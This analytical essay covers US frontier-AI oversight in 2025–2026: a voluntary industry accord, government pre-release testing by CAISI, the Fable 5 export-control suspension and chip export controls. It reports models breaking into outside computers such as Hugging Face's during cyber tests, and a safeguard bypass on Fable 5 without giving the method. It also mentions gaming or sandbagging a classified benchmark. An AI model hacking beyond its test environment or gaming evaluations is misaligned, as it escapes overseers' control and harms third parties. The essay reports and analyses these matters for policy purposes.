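If monitoring during training revealed, for example, that a model had broken into a computer outside its test environment, the internal team would ask why the controls allowed this, an outside evaluator would test the repair, and both would report to the board committee. The committee could then delay the model, but none of the four layers requires it to.

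The accord is broader than section 4.2 in some ways. Biden asked for test results, while the accord has companies run continuous controls and monitor whether they work. It also brings in outsiders, which matters because developers have mostly assessed the safety of their own models. But under the four layers the results go to the company's own board, whereas under section 4.2 they went to the government.

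Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Until they agree, one evaluator could spend months attacking a model while another reads the developer's own documents, and both companies could claim to have met the commitment.

US listed companies have a similar arrangement for their accounts, with internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. But the law requires the audit, a regulator inspects the auditors, and executives can go to prison for false statements. The accord copies this structure without the penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

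The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Such a law could help companies that keep their promises, because their competitors could no longer avoid the cost of taking the same steps.

### A new name and a new task force

The same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which introduced the official name "Super Intelligence" and put no duty on developers. He disliked the word "artificial" because he thought it made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

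The order could still affect the law later. It gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence and say whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. Statutes and regulations keep their existing wording in the meantime. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* warned that federal terms might diverge from those in state laws and international standards. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, for example, a system could count as "AI" under a state law but not under a federal one.

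On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials to coordinate federal policy and ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are FTC head Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

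The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting in mid-October. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported that the Force also asked the president's council of science advisers to study three sets of risks: cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them. Clayton said the members had agreed on a way to make sure companies carry out the accord, but he did not explain what would happen if a company failed to do so.

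The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report is due in the first half of February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report will cover the risks of AI, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards.

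The task force has not yet published its report, so interviews with its members are the best guide to their thinking. On 12 October Kupor said the aim was to "continue to win, which we are winning", and to do so responsibly. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check the results and enforce the law. Those powers would add the government oversight that the accord lacks. Officials would not just "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work, he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

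Kupor also argued against slowing AI development, because adversaries would carry on regardless. They would, but a leading country can lose some time and still be ahead. Kupor would need to show that the delay would erase the lead or achieve too little.

Critics doubted that the Force would have any power. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody knew whether his role would include setting safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. A president can dissolve a task force even more easily than he can revoke an order, and Trahan said the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

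The Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence task force of its own, under a memorandum of 13 October that it made public on 5 November. It absorbed the task force that Trump had created to challenge state AI laws. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists its other work, including coordinating prosecutions for the misuse of AI and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The same body therefore challenges state rules on developers and pursues criminals and foreign agents who misuse AI.

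### Small cost or first step to licensing

By late 2026 the federal government had used or considered several ways of making developers account for their models.

| Measure | Who it covers | What it involves | Legal force in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 4.2 of the 2023 order | Developers and cluster owners above the thresholds | Reports to the government on training, security and test results | None since January 2025 |
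| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls, outside evaluation and board oversight | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers that train models above 10^26 operations | Risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | None, as a bill under revision |
| Proposal in the Force's charter | AI laboratories | Notice to the government of breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards | None, as an idea under study |

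Supporters of compulsory reporting can argue that it cost frontier developers very little. An H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so training a model at the general threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or almost $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Ten employees paid $300,000 a year to spend six months on reports would cost $1.5 million, about 1% of the training bill. Developers did not have to wait for an answer, so reporting did not reduce the American lead in models.

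The argument is much weaker for biological models. A model at the lower threshold needs a thousandth of the computation, which would cost about $140,000 on the same assumptions. Even a report that cost a tenth as much as the one above would double the cost of the project. A university laboratory might reasonably have trained a smaller model to avoid having to report.

Besides taking staff time, the reports would have created a security risk. Officials would have learned from them where the largest clusters were and how companies protected their most valuable models. Foreign spies would have wanted the same information, so the government would have had to guard it at least as well as the companies did.

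Opponents worried more about what reporting might lead to. The Action Plan objected to the regime that the 2023 order "foreshadowed". The order itself shows that Biden was considering further rules. He let the Commerce Department change the thresholds, and he asked the homeland security secretary for recommendations on "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Those recommendations were to include requirements for safety evaluations.

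Licensing, however, is a much bigger step than reporting, because a developer must apply, meet a standard and wait for permission. Section 4.2 set no standard or waiting period, and the power to collect information does not include the power to refuse permission. To require licences, Biden or a successor would probably have needed a new law from Congress, which has not passed even a reporting duty for frontier developers. More plausibly, officials would have learned from the reports which models were dangerous and which tests revealed it, making a licensing law easier to write, though they could equally have learned that licensing was unnecessary.

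Events after the revocation also weaken the argument that ending the reports would prevent further regulation. California introduced its own reporting, other states passed new rules, and the companies accepted outside evaluation. Warner welcomed Trump's voluntary testing order of June 2026 but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to Newsday.

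New proposals go further than Biden's reporting categories in some respects. In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. Biden's requirement that companies report "any ongoing or planned activities" in training might have covered some of this, but it did not explicitly mention the use of AI to develop models.

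Competition with China is a poor reason to oppose compulsory reports on their own, because a developer can file them without delaying a model. It becomes a better reason only if the reports are likely to lead to licences that cause delay. Trump's officials linked reports to licences when they objected to Biden's order, but 21 months after revoking it they were studying compulsory reports.

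## Government testing of models before release

Biden's reporting duty required developers to tell the government how their models had performed in the developers' own tests. Pre-release testing lets officials check for themselves. Since 2023, one small office in the Commerce Department has done most of this work. It was called the AI Safety Institute (AISI) under Biden and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under Trump. No law has ever required a developer to give the office a model.

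### The AI Safety Institute, 2023–2025

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order. It was part of NIST, which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute in the 2024 fiscal year. Training one model at the 2023 order's threshold would have cost about 14 times that amount. Britain had set aside £100 million for the body that became its own institute.

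With a small staff and little money, AISI depended on developers for access to their models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after public release. By the end of the year, AISI and its British counterpart had published test results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for OpenAI's o1.

In section 3.3 of the 2024 memorandum, the Biden administration made AISI the government's main contact for developers and put it in charge of unclassified tests. The National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in codes and electronic spying, would run classified tests of whether a model could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, would test for nuclear and radiological dangers. Separating classified from unclassified testing was sensible because a realistic test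 of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon has to contain nuclear secrets.

The NSA and the Energy Department had 120 days to build the capacity for rapid testing. The Energy Department then had to complete its first evaluation of a model within 30 days of receiving it. Where appropriate, the evaluation had to include a version of the model modified to perform better. Trump's June 2026 order would also give the government up to 30 days with a model.

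Other tasks for AISI included:

- guidance for developers on measuring dangerous capabilities, preventing misuse and checking that safeguards work;
- benchmarks for abilities such as science, mathematics and programming;
- feedback to each developer on the risks found and possible fixes, before the model's release.

If any agency decided that a model could seriously harm public safety, AISI would tell the developer and pass on recommendations, which the developer could ignore. The instruction to test at least two models was also "subject to private sector cooperation".

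### A new name and more agreements

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, he presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", but the centre's core work stayed largely the same. It remained part of NIST and the industry's main contact, and it still tested for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

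The differences were mostly in emphasis. The Commerce Department asked CAISI to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and to assess foreign AI systems, which led to its reports on DeepSeek and other Chinese developers. Its stated mission no longer included testing for risks to civil rights, which Biden had wanted where appropriate.

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their existing agreements to match the Action Plan. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, although Meta was not among the five companies. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models. The Commerce Department's total does not show how thorough the assessments were or whether developers changed anything as a result.

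Under the new agreements, CAISI could test models in classified settings and with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. Someone who steals the model or gets around its refusals gains that ability, so evaluators need to measure what the model can do as well as what it normally does.

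CAISI's position in government was not secure, despite its partnerships. Congress had not passed a law establishing the centre, so a future commerce secretary could rename it again or close it. Tom's Hardware reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of director after four days. He had given up his Anthropic shares to take the post, but White House officials reportedly disliked his ties to the company, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall replaced him.

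### Claude Mythos Preview and the draft order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but itself chose to give access only to selected organisations, a decision that brought pre-release testing back to the White House's attention. The model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let organisations use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

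Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the model. About 50 organisations had access to it by the end of April. Anthropic wanted to add another 70, but the White House objected, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power to serve everyone.

Officials considered requiring the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). An early draft of an executive order would have made vetting compulsory, Tom's Hardware reported. By 21 May, when Trump was due to sign the order, it called for a voluntary review of up to 90 days.

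The White House had already briefed the companies on the order, as Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) noted, and expected technology executives at the signing ceremony. Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Two days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had sounded more open to the idea, saying the administration was "trying to balance that safety against innovation", according to Binkley and O'Brien's *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). Serena Booth, a Brown University computer scientist, told them that the on-and-off signing reflected competing factions in the administration.

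David Sacks, who still advised Trump, was in the faction that wanted less testing. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, the cancellation came after Sacks got involved, though Trump was also "not keen" on the order.

Even a voluntary review could worry a developer in a hurry. The government buys AI, controls exports and can cause trouble for a company in other ways, so the developer might reasonably doubt that it was free to refuse. The events of June would support that doubt.

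### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June. The White House gave officials 60 days to design a process with the following steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the NSA uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered.
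4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access, with the aim of protecting vital services.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, not when the public does. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 September and its partners received it on 1 October, the public might not get it until November. But "up to 30 days" also allows a much shorter test.

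The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not necessarily qualify as a covered model, though CAISI could still examine it under its own agreements. The order also moved authority towards the security agencies. Under Biden's memorandum, the Commerce Department led unclassified testing and the NSA ran classified cyber tests. Trump's order has the NSA's director decide which models are covered, with the Commerce Department as one of several bodies to consult.

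Sacks won most of what he wanted in the final negotiations. A source told Axios that he secured the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory. He and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pushed for the licensing clause.

That clause provides only that nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence or preclearance. Some reports overstated it, including Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), which described it as forbidding agencies to impose licences. Agencies cannot use that section to create a licence, but they keep any powers they have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

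### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cyber defenders. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on both, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

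A report by researchers at Amazon, rather than a government test, had prompted the controls. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the controls denied attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone with the report could check it by running the other models.

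Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers for signs of misuse. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming work more often than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 back for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other conditions, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. The government has not published the original directive, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026)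 starts from Anthropic's description of it.

On 26 June, OpenAI similarly launched its GPT-5.6 models, the most capable of which was called Sol, to a small group of partners before a general release. OpenAI said that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that officials had asked it to begin with a limited preview. The government approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web (2026), which called this a step beyond the voluntary review in Trump's order. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026). It released Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved the release (Quartz, 2026).

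Both episodes look much more like licensing than the June order does. In each, a company had a finished model, officials objected to wide access, and access widened once the officials agreed. The restriction on Anthropic was compulsory. OpenAI formally received only a request, but it came two weeks after the government had shown that it could force a competitor to restrict access.

The published accounts do not show that a government test caused either delay. Amazon's researchers found the bypass in Fable 5, and OpenAI did not mention a government test result as a reason for Sol's limited preview. CAISI's tests seem to have mattered most at the end of the Fable 5 episode, when they gave officials some grounds for letting the model return.

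In a clearer case, government testing led OpenAI to change a product, though it was already on sale. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another trick to take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Testing can therefore make a system safer without noticeable delay if the fault is easy to repair and the developer wants to repair it.

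### Whether CAISI had to stop publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Trump's order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, who said that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among those who gave the instruction. CAISI would continue to test models and share results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

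A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, saying only that "numerous agencies" contributed to Trump's AI agenda. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that CAISI's findings help other researchers and show businesses the weaknesses of Chinese models. His letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for the instruction, so it does not independently confirm the report.

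CAISI likely received an instruction to pause publishing, though this has not been officially confirmed. Any pause was short or had exceptions, because CAISI did not stop publishing altogether. In July it published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, with some scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it later published its work on Kimi K3 with the British institute.

A selective pause would still matter. If CAISI published only tests of Chinese models, with a few American scores for comparison, readers would learn very little about dangerous faults in American models. Secrecy is easier to defend when a report would help attackers, such as by explaining how to get around a model's safeguards. Even then, evaluators can usually leave out the method and still publish whether they found a vulnerability, how serious it was, and whether the developer fixed it.

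### An unpublished framework

The 60-day deadline for the voluntary framework fell on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework was complete, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August White House staff discussed it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Only participating companies will see the details, according to three people cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

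Trump's order made the cyber benchmark classified but did not require secrecy for the framework as a whole. Developers who knew the exact questions in the benchmark could train a model to pass, or to do badly enough to fall below the threshold. Publishing who takes part, how long a test lasts and what happens after a bad result would not reveal the questions.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, could not understand why the White House was keeping the framework private. He argued that such an important technology needs public, mandatory rules, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objected that outsiders would not know the criteria, the trusted partners or even which companies had been invited. Cato opposes regulation and McGuire, a security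 expert, wants firmer rules, so it is unusual that they made nearly the same complaint.

A Semafor columnist partly defended the administration. He thought there was little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe. In his view, the framework is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a good reason to keep some test results secret, but a weaker one for hiding the procedure. It also suggests that the framework will help the government's own cyber attackers and defenders more than it will raise public confidence.

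As of 10 September, the White House had not published the framework, CBS News reported, so outsiders cannot count the models that have passed through it or check whether officials kept to the 30-day limit. The best evidence of how officials treat new models comes from the weeks before the framework existed. Besides dealing with Anthropic and OpenAI, the government received Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber model before its July release, Forlini noted. No dispute was reported in that case.

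### What a test costs in time

Trump objected in May that a review could cause America to lose its lead. The simplest way to check this is to assume the worst case, in which each day of testing delays a release by a full day and Chinese developers keep their usual pace. The table compares four testing periods with three estimates of the lead in model performance: four months (the low end of the British institute's estimate for open models), seven months (Epoch AI's average) and eight months (CAISI's estimate of May 2026).

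| Period | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead | Share of an 8-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days, the maximum in the May draft | 74% | 42% | 37% |
| 30 days, the maximum in the June order | 25% | 14% | 12% |
| 19 days, Fable 5's suspension | 16% | 9% | 8% |
| 13 days, GPT-5.6 Sol's limited preview | 11% | 6% | 5% |

Even in this worst case, a 30-day test would leave most of the lead intact on any of the three estimates.

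The worst case is also unrealistic, because government evaluators can test a model while its developer prepares it for release. After training ends, the developer still has to run its own safety tests, train classifiers, prepare its computers for customers and write documentation. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 Sol and strengthening its defences.

Suppose the government needs g days and the developer has w days of its own work left. If both start on the same day, the test delays the release by:

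g − w days if g is larger than w, and otherwise not at all.

A 30-day test would not delay a developer with 45 days of work left, but a 90-day test would delay it by 45 days, or 21% of a seven-month lead. Cutting the period from 90 days to 30 could therefore reduce the delay by much more than two-thirds, and in this example would eliminate it.

The calculation assumes that the test finds nothing serious. If evaluators find a fault on day 25 and the developer needs 20 days to repair it and have it tested again, the model is ready on day 45. That causes no delay if the developer's own work takes 45 days, but it causes a 15-day delay if that work takes 30. The delay comes from repairing a dangerous fault, and a careful developer would have accepted it anyway if its own staff had found the fault first.

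Evaluators save the most time if they get a nearly finished model early. But its capabilities may still change, and developers sometimes add safeguards in the last weeks before release, so some tests have to wait for the final version. Evaluators could measure the model's raw capabilities first and test only the safeguards at the end.

Under the order's staged release, the government's 30 days come before the trusted partners' period, so the two cannot overlap, even if the government's test overlaps with the developer's other work. A company that had planned to release its model directly to the public might wait for both. But developers may choose a partner period for a model that is very good at hacking without any government request, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

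Fable 5 was suspended after Anthropic had released it, so the delay could not overlap with launch preparations, and customers lost a product they were using. That made it the most expensive kind of delay for its length. An earlier government test might have found the same bypass while Anthropic was still preparing the launch. The best commercial argument for testing before release is that two or three weeks of testing alongside those preparations may cost a company less than a sudden withdrawal.

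Testing before release may shrink the American lead in models that customers can use by a few weeks while leaving the lead in what developers can build almost the same, because a developer can train its next model during the test. The lead in what developers can build would also shrink if the delay lost enough sales to reduce research spending, or if testing occupied many of the company's best engineers. Anthropic has promised technical staff and a significant amount of computing power for government tests, so testing does take resources away from other work, but those staff may find faults that the company would otherwise have had to fix later.

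A test can also provide the early warning that the 2024 memorandum and the Action Plan expected the American lead to give. Delaying a release by a month might then shorten the lead in models by a month, but allow that time to be used to improve defences. Trump's order provides for this by creating a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding and fixing flaws.

In June, officials accepted delays within the range that Trump had just refused to invite companies to accept. They did not say that the American lead left time for these delays. When Mythos 5 became partly available again, a Commerce Department spokesman said that officials had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security", according to Fortune (2026). He was defending the speed of the review, "just two weeks", rather than the decision to hold the model back.

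### What voluntary testing can and cannot do

One argument for voluntary testing is that evaluators need the developer's cooperation. To test a frontier model well, they may want versions without safeguards, advice on getting the best performance from it, and engineers who can explain a strange result. A company that resents a test can meet a law's literal requirements without providing any of this. Under the voluntary agreements, five leading developers offered access, and CAISI could begin without waiting for Congress. Nextgov/FCW reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, supported CAISI's role in the May agreements on a voluntary basis.

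Voluntary tests are also easier to update than tests written into law, though Congress could make testing mandatory and still keep it flexible by letting CAISI or the NSA choose the tests.

The main weakness of voluntary testing is that it cannot stop a release. If CAISI found that a model could help an amateur attack a power grid, it could warn the developer, but the developer could still release the model the next day. The developer would risk its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, which will be enough to restrain most large companies most of the time. A company that is short of money or close to losing its position to a competitor is harder to restrain, because it has the most to gain from a quick release. It is also the least likely to offer its model for testing.

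High participation in voluntary testing is reassuring only if the models that companies withhold are no more dangerous than the ones they submit. If nine of ten developers submit their models and the tenth does not because it suspects a problem, the government may miss the only dangerous model. The framework may also leave out whole groups of models. According to Semafor, Politico reported that it would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones. Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer, although CAISI can test their open models after release.

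Government power without clear rules creates the opposite danger, that officials will be harsher on companies they dislike. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that a government role in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic had reason to worry because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk earlier in 2026, in a dispute over the military use of its models, and the company was suing. There is no proof that this dispute influenced the export controls on Fable 5, and OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, also had to wait. But without a published standard, Anthropic could not prove that it had been treated differently, nor could the government easily disprove it.

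The events of June therefore weaken the idea that avoiding a licensing law keeps companies free. A law could have set a deadline, a standard of evidence and a right of appeal. Anthropic had none of these protections when its customers lost access within hours. It later called for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers, with a durable and transparent process for government involvement in releases. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its competitors had to meet the same requirements. OpenAI asked for a "repeatable process for future model releases", but hoped to get it through the framework in Trump's order.

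Testing before release, voluntary or not, also comes too late for some dangers, because a model can break into other people's computers before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their cyber abilities, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents. Under the June order, a developer can consult the government about a model it is still building, but the government gets access to the model at most 30 days before the first partners do. By then the developer may have been running the model for months.

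## Chip export controls and data centre policy

Export controls can lengthen the American lead in AI by slowing China, while testing can use up part of that lead. Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. From 2022 the US government restricted which of these chips China could buy. It also tried to speed up the building of data centres at home. Both policies could give American developers more time for safety work, but only if someone intended to use the time that way.

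### Two generations, or as many as possible

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking and have several domestic sources of the most advanced chips. A generation has recently lasted two to three years, so the goal amounts to a lead of four to six years, far longer than any estimate of the lead in models. The commission was worried about supply because the country relied almost entirely on foreign factories to make the chips its defence systems needed, even though American companies designed the best ones.

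A government with a fixed target for its lead can tell when it has some to spare. If the goal is a lead of two generations and the country is three ahead, it could give up one. The commission did not draw this conclusion, and its executive summary presents the lead purely as protection for American security.

Congress paid for part of the plan with the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed on 9 August 2022. The Act provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, about $11 billion for research and a 25% tax credit. Companies that took the subsidies could not substantially expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. The Commerce Department asked companies seeking large grants how they would provide childcare for their workers, but it set no conditions about the safety of the AI that would run on the chips. Trump criticised the Act, but in August 2025 his administration used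 money from it to buy about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel.

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He was speaking at a conference held by a think tank that Eric Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work.

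If the aim is a maximum lead in chips, the government can never treat any of that lead as spare. This problem predates Trump's goal of "unchallenged" dominance, which shares it. Sullivan could have argued that a maximum lead would let American developers be more careful with their models, but his stated reason was national security, and he did not propose using the lead that way.

### The controls of 2022 to 2024

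On 7 October 2022, three weeks after Sullivan's speech, the Commerce Department began to require licences to export the most powerful AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips to China. Officials would normally refuse the licences. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security later said that the controls restricted China's ability to buy and make chips "critical for military advantage".

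The first version of the controls covered only chips that exceeded both a limit on calculating speed and a limit on how fast they exchanged data with other chips. For about a year, Nvidia legally sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on roughly 2,000 H800s. Chips that a company already owns keep working after a ban, so controls often take years to have their full effect.

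In October 2023 the department dropped the test of connection speed, which brought the A800 and H800 chips under the export controls. It also extended its licence requirements for chipmaking equipment beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs, described the December rules as "aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI" and at hindering a Chinese chip industry.

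Delaying China's development gives the United States extra time. Six weeks earlier, the Biden administration had made AISI responsible for testing frontier models. It was therefore lengthening the American lead while building a testing programme, but it did not connect the two, for example by saying that the controls would give American developers more time for tests.

### The H20 and H200 against the threshold

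Since October 2023 the controls have measured a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Officials use whichever precision gives the highest result. Nvidia's published speeds for 16-bit numbers give:

- H20: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370
- H200: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The main threshold is 4,800. The H20 scores about half of that, and the H200 scores 3.3 times the threshold. A second threshold starts at 2,400 for chips with enough performance per unit area of silicon, and the H20 is only about 1% below it. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to fit within the American limits.

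TPP leaves out memory. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again and again, so fast memory can matter more than fast arithmetic. The H20 can move about 4 terabytes of data per second, slightly more than the H100, but it is much slower at arithmetic. The H20 is therefore poor at training frontier models but good at running them. Newer models "think" at length before they answer, so running them takes up a larger share of computing. As developers relied more on this method, a threshold based on arithmetic alone became less suitable.

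### The diffusion rule and its security conditions

A week before Biden left office, his officials issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied worldwide. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) quotes the rule's three tests for a licence: the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power, and "the security requirements agreed to by the recipient".

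| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close allies | The United States and 18 others | Almost unlimited |
| Middle group | Most of the world | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, and more for approved data centre operators |
| Embargoed countries | China, Russia and others | Normally refused |

Operators seeking approval would have had to meet baseline security obligations from 15 January 2026, according to JD Supra. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's 2023 order. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised the offer as access to the best American models and chips for those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations".

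This rule came closer than any other chip rule to combining the American lead with safety. Operators of large data centres in the middle group of countries had to protect the models inside from theft. Washington was thus using its lead in chips to set rules for others. However, the conditions were mainly about security, and a model that is secure from theft can still be dangerous to its users. The conditions also did not require American developers to do anything that would have slowed the development of their own models.

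Industry and several allied governments protested against the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's officials announced that they would not enforce it and would write a replacement "in the future", Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. The replacement took 18 months. Until then, it was unclear which parts of the original rule still applied, including parts that only restated older guidance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

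The withdrawal also left gaps in the controls on China. Chinese companies may have obtained Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips without the necessary licences, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Quartz (2026) traced this gap to the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule. In May 2026 the Commerce Department said in guidance that such subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023. The administration had therefore let part of the US lead in chips weaken, despite saying it wanted dominance, and had gained no time for safety.

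### From the H20 ban to a share of sales

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by requiring a licence, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and commitments. The administration reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China. Few sales followed, because Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the H20.

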